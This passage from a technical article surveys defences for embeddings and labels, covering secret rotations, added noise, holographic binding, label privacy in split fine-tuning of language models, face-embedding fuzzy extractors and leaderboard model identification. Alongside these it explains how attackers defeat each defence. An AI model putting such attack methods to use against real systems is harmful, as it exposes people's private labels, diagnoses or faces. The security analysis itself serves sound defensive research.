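Suppose the owner rotates every embedding e with the same secret matrix R, multiplies it by a secret number α and adds a secret vector d. The numbers in the table then look completely different. But the new distance between two embeddings p and q is

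‖(αRp + d) − (αRq + d)‖ = α‖p − q‖

A shift applied to every embedding cancels when one is subtracted from another, and a rotation doesn't change lengths, so only the scaling affects distances, and it multiplies them all by the same factor. K-means therefore returns the same clusters from the same starting items, and the silhouette score and the ratio D/s don't change. Shuffling the numbers inside every vector into one fixed secret order also preserves distances, so it fails too.

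*Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) considers a thief who copies a commercial encoder and uses these transformations on its output to erase a watermark, a hidden signal that would prove the theft. The transformed vectors were still useful for classification. With OpenAI text embeddings, accuracy on AG News fell from 95.2% to 94.3%, and the largest drop in six tests was 2.8 points. An exact rotation loses no information, so these drops probably come from retraining the classifier.

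Zhang and colleagues also estimate the secret rotation, using 5,000 items whose vectors they have in both original and rotated form. A thief can cluster the table without this step, and needs it only to use tools that depend on the original coordinates, such as a head trained on the thief's own labelled items or the CLIP embeddings of class names. Even then, the thief may not need pairs, since mini-vec2vec fits a rotation between two collections of text vectors without them.

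A secret matrix that stretches some directions more than others changes the relative distances between embeddings. The thief can respond by whitening the table, which means rescaling it until it has the same spread in every direction. If the secret matrix is invertible, the result is a rotation of the whitened original vectors, so the matrix has no effect on how well the whitened vectors cluster. Whitening itself may make the clustering better or worse than it was with the original vectors.

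Rotating each vector with its own secret matrix would hide the distances between vectors, but the owner would have to undo every rotation before searching for similar records.

### What noise costs

The owner can make the clusters overlap by adding noise to the embeddings. In the earlier example of two round classes whose averages are four spreads apart, the attacker mislabels 2.3% of items. Variances add, so noise with 1.73 times the original spread in every direction doubles the total spread. The averages are then two of the new spreads apart, and the error rate rises to 15.9%. For an item at its class average, the odds that the attacker labels it correctly fall from about 3,000 to 1 to about 7 to 1.

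The noise also raises the error rate of the owner's classifier to 15.9% if it works on the noisy vectors, because the best decision boundary is the same for the owner and the attacker. The owner can keep a clean copy of the vectors for its own use, but then has to protect that copy.

The owner should also add the noise only once. If a thief obtains ten copies of the table, each with fresh noise, averaging them brings the error rate back down to about 4%.

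Noise does less harm to other uses of the embeddings if the owner adds it only along directions that separate the classes. In this example, the classes differ only along the line joining their averages. Noise along that line alone hides the classes as well as noise in all 512 directions, but typically moves each vector by 1.7 spreads instead of 39. A hospital could hide a diagnosis this way and still search for scans that look alike in other respects. Targeting the noise wouldn't help if the hospital needed the vectors to predict that diagnosis.

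Some defences for training gradients also use aimed noise. Liu and colleagues describe one, GradPerturb, in their survey of split learning for language models. It adds noise along the difference between the gradients for the true label and an alternative label. Another method, Marvell, shapes the noise to make the gradients of the two classes hard to tell apart. Aimed noise is less reliable for stored embeddings than the example suggests, because real classes can differ in more than their averages, and a trained head may still detect those other differences.

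### A fresh secret for every input

Alam, Raff and colleagues (2022), in *Deploying Convolutional Networks on Untrusted Platforms Using 2D Holographic Reduced Representations*, designed a scheme for a client who wants an untrusted host to do most of the work of classifying a picture. They call it Connectionist Symbolic Pseudo Secrets. It relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves, each with a strength and a position. The scheme has three steps:

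1. The client draws a new random secret and binds it to the picture by circular convolution, which shifts each wave by an amount that depends on the secret.
2. The host runs a large network on the bound picture and returns an output of the same size.
3. The client uses the secret to unbind the output, then runs a small network that predicts the class.

During training, a second small network learns to predict the class from the host's output without unbinding it. The training procedure reverses the sign of this network's gradient before passing it to the large network. The large network therefore learns to produce outputs that are informative only with the secret.

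Alam and colleagues tried five clustering algorithms on the outputs, assuming that the attacker knew the number of classes. They also trained attackers on true labels, using either the outputs or the bound pictures. The table gives the best clustering result for each dataset:

| Dataset (classes) | Ordinary network | Client, with secrets | Best ARI on outputs | Attacker trained on outputs | Attacker trained on bound pictures |
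|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (10) | 98.80% | 98.51% | 0.015 | 19.72% | 81.23% |
| SVHN (10) | 93.76% | 88.44% | 0.0006 | 21.13% | 39.61% |
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 83.57% | 78.21% | 0.002 | 12.91% | 43.40% |
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 62.59% | 48.84% | 0.0005 | 2.66% | 16.58% |
| Mini-ImageNet (100) | 55.73% | 40.99% | 0.0009 | 4.68% | 16.00% |

Clustering the outputs revealed almost nothing, with an ARI of at most 0.015. But the outputs still contained some label information. On MNIST, the attacker trained on them scored 19.72%, when chance is about 10%. The 12.91% on CIFAR-10 is also clearly above chance, because the test set has 10,000 pictures and luck would rarely move the score by more than half a point. The 21.13% on SVHN is weaker evidence, because about 19.6% of the test pictures show a 1, so always answering "1" would do nearly as well.

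The bound pictures reveal much more. Clustering them also fails, with an ARI of at most 0.012, but an attack model trained on them labelled 81% of MNIST pictures correctly. An owner who tested only clustering would have wrongly concluded that the bound pictures were safe.

Every wave in the secret has a strength of 1, so binding changes the positions of the picture's waves but not their strengths. The host can therefore calculate the original picture's wave strengths exactly, without the secret. Binding in effect gives each picture its own secret rotation, and this randomness defeats clustering on the bound pictures. Clustering the strengths instead would avoid that randomness, though the resulting groups might not match the classes.

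The client loses little accuracy on MNIST but 14 to 15 percentage points on the two datasets with a hundred classes. Sending the same picture up to ten times with different secrets and averaging the predictions recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy. However, the bound pictures all have the same wave strengths, so the host can tell that they show the same picture. Repetition also defeats the purpose of using a host, because the client does 34% of the computation itself on CIFAR-10, so three queries take it as much computation as running the whole network once.

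The scheme's main advantage is speed. It classified the CIFAR-10 test set in 7.6 seconds. Alam and colleagues estimated that homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data, would take more than 21 hours even with a network too small to be useful. They stress that their scheme is not real encryption and advise against relying on it where privacy is essential. Nobody seems to have published an attack on it, but the leak of wave strengths follows from the scheme's formula.

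An owner who only needs to store vectors can use ordinary encryption, which doesn't reduce accuracy. This protects the vectors as long as the thief doesn't also get the key.

### Private labels when a host fine-tunes the model

Companies often adapt a large language model by fine-tuning it on a provider's computers. *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (Zmushko, Mansurov and colleagues, 2024) considers a client who lets the provider see the texts but wants to keep the labels private. For example, the texts might be public social media pages, and the labels a bank's records about the people who wrote them.

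This is a form of split learning in which the client keeps the head and the labels, and the provider runs the rest of the model. In the provider's part, training changes only the adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that make up less than 0.1% of the model in these experiments.

Training still moves the embeddings of different classes apart, as it does in an ordinary classifier. The embeddings of positive and negative film reviews overlap at the start, but k-means can eventually separate them. With two classes, the provider then only needs to learn which cluster is which to label the entire dataset.

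Zmushko and colleagues' defence, P³EFT, protects the gradients and the embeddings separately. To protect a gradient g, the client draws a large random vector z, sends g + z to one server and g − z to another, and averages the results. This gives the exact adapter update because the update is linear in g. Neither server can recover g unless they cooperate. In a test on film reviews, a classifier trained on the disguised gradients from one server was at most 50.4% accurate on new gradients, where chance was 50%.

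Labels are harder to protect with a single server. The client can split each gradient into several vectors and keep secret the numbers needed to recombine them. But if the server also knows the client's head, the paper's method needs as many vectors as there are texts in the batch to protect every label, and each vector requires another pass through the model. The server may also be able to work out the gradient by comparing the adapters before and after an update.

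To protect the embeddings, the client trains two sets of adapters and mixes their outputs with secret weights. Suppose the weights for one coordinate are 3 and −2. If the two outputs are 1.1 and 0.9 for a positive review, the mixture is 3.3 − 1.8 = 1.5. If they are 0.9 and 1.1 for a negative review, it is 2.7 − 2.2 = 0.5. A difference of 0.2 in each output becomes a difference of 1 in the mixture. At every training step, the client also fits a linear head to predict the labels from each set's output, and adjusts the adapters to make that head fail.

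The table gives accuracy first and leakage second, in per cent. Leakage is the highest score that any of three attacks, including k-means, reached at any point in training. Chance is about 50 for SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews) and QNLI (whether a sentence answers a question), and about 33 for MNLI (whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither).

| Model and task | Head only, no adapters | Ordinary fine-tuning | P³EFT |
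|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, SST-2 | 82.9 / 53.9 | 96.9 / 99.1 | 96.5 / 62.6 |
| DeBERTa, QNLI | 72.6 / 51.5 | 96.0 / 99.1 | 95.6 / 74.6 |
| DeBERTa, MNLI | 49.2 / 34.2 | 91.9 / 91.5 | 86.9 / 37.4 |
| Flan-T5, SST-2 | 92.8 / 55.8 | 96.1 / 98.3 | 96.1 / 74.1 |
| Flan-T5, QNLI | 83.2 / 58.7 | 95.3 / 98.9 | 94.7 / 63.0 |
| Flan-T5, MNLI | 73.9 / 34.6 | 90.5 / 85.9 | 90.1 / 40.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, SST-2 | 94.6 / 59.1 | 97.4 / 99.3 | 95.8 / 68.9 |
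| LLaMA-2 7B, QNLI | 77.0 / 53.3 | 95.0 / 85.5 | 94.7 / 62.9 |

P³EFT usually lowered accuracy by less than two points and cut leakage substantially, though seldom to chance level. Whether it is worth using depends on the model. For LLaMA-2 on film reviews, training only a head reached 94.6% accuracy without sending the provider anything that depended on the labels. P³EFT was 1.2 points more accurate but leaked more.

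The labels of film reviews are also easy to recover, because a provider who can read a review can usually tell whether it is positive. The defence matters more for labels that the text doesn't reveal, such as whether its author repaid a loan.

Adding noise to the labels worked less well. Zmushko and colleagues used DeBERTa and SST-2 to test a method that trains partly on randomly flipped labels. One setting gave 85.0% accuracy with a leakage of 64.9. Slightly less noise raised accuracy to 92.3%, but also raised leakage to 97.2.

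The leakage scores only cover attackers without labelled examples. In a variant with a single set of adapters and no mixing, the strongest attack on SST-2 scored 62.9, but the client's own head, a single linear layer, labelled 95.5% of reviews correctly from the same kind of vector. A provider with enough labelled reviews could train such a layer too. Mixing two sets of adapters doesn't prevent this if one provider runs both, because the client's head is a linear function of both outputs. The provider can fit that function from labelled examples without knowing the secret weights.

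Some of the newer defences in the survey by Liu and colleagues are for language models whose labels are the next words of a private text. Fine-tuned weights stay close to the public model's weights, which an attacker can exploit, so DualGuard changes the client's part of the model until it no longer resembles the public version. TextObfuscator adds noise within groups of words that serve a similar function, while training keeps the groups apart. This hides which word the client used but makes the groups clearer, so it would be a poor choice for an owner who needs to keep the group secret.

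### Hashing stored face embeddings

A face login system stores an embedding of each user's face and compares it with a new photo at every login. Websites protect stored passwords by hashing them, which turns each password into a string that is hard to reverse. Ordinary hashing doesn't work for faces because two photos of the same person give slightly different embeddings and therefore unrelated hashes. A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that tolerates such differences.

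*Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) shows how to break earlier schemes of this kind and proposes a new one, Snapper-FE. The earlier schemes stored the offset between an embedding and a nearby point on a fixed grid, and that offset revealed a lot about the face. A diffusion model trained on the offsets produced faces close enough to count as the same person in 61% to 99.8% of cases.

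Snapper-FE splits the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, rounds each block to a grid point and stores only a hash of that point, not an offset. At login it repeats this with the new photo and accepts it if at least four of the 21 hashes match. Each user has different hash keys, so two users with similar faces get unrelated hashes, and clustering the stored hashes directly should reveal nothing.

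With this scheme, the faces from the diffusion model passed the system's own check in 3.6% to 4.0% of cases, no more often than photos of random people. A login takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The main drawback is lower accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the share of genuine users accepted fell from 91.1% to 83.5%, while the share of impostors accepted rose from 0.6% to 4.0%. Taking several photos at login and using a majority vote raised the first figure to over 92% and lowered the second to under 2%. The owner can also no longer use the embeddings for anything except checking a match, so the method suits a login system but not a searchable vector database.

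Prabhakar and colleagues tested whether attackers could reconstruct faces, not whether they could infer a class such as sex or age group. A thief might be able to infer the class without reconstructing the face. The hash keys are in the stolen database, so the thief can run the login check on any photo. With 10,000 labelled public photos and a 4% false match rate, each stolen record would match about 400 of them. If most of the matches were photos of older women, the record would probably belong to an older woman.

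The security proof assumes that each block is hard to guess, even for someone who knows the blocks before it. With the 32-bit hashes in the experiments, limiting the proof's error term to 1% would take about 52 bits of uncertainty per block. Not knowing which of the eight billion people alive is in a photo accounts for only 33 bits. Differences between photos of the same person can't add much, because their blocks have to match often enough for logins to work. The proof therefore doesn't seem to cover real faces at these settings. Prabhakar and colleagues leave measuring the uncertainty in real faces to future work.

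### Moving images out of their cluster

On public leaderboards for image generators, visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt and vote for the better one. The leaderboards hide which models made the pictures so that nobody can vote for a favourite model. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found that each model's pictures for a given prompt form a tight cluster in the embedding space of a public encoder. The model is the class that the attacker wants to recover in this case.

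The attacker can produce labelled examples, so it doesn't need a clustering algorithm. It gives the same prompt to all 22 models, averages the embeddings of each model's pictures, and picks the model whose average is closest to the embedding of the leaderboard picture. This identified the right model 91% of the time with 30 pictures per model and about 62% of the time with one, compared with 4.5% for guessing.

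As a defence, Naseh and colleagues made small changes to a picture's pixels that moved its embedding away from its original position and towards that of a picture from the least similar model. They optimised the changes against several encoders at once because the leaderboard's operators may not know which encoder the attacker uses.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Right model ranked first | Right model in top three |
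|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 97% |
| 2 | 75% | 85% |
| 4 | 54% | 77% |
| 8 | 46% | 64% |

Even the strongest version left the attacker about ten times as accurate as guessing, and the larger changes were more visible, which could affect the votes. In the tests with the smallest change, adding random noise to the picture lowered the attacker's accuracy slightly further, from 75% to 69%, and running it through an upscaler lowered it to 72%. According to the paper's discussion, however, standard denoising can often reverse such changes.

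An attacker who knows about the defence could also apply it to their own reference pictures. If the defence pushes most of a model's pictures for a prompt in the same direction, those pictures may still cluster in a new place. The attacker could then find that cluster by averaging the altered reference pictures.
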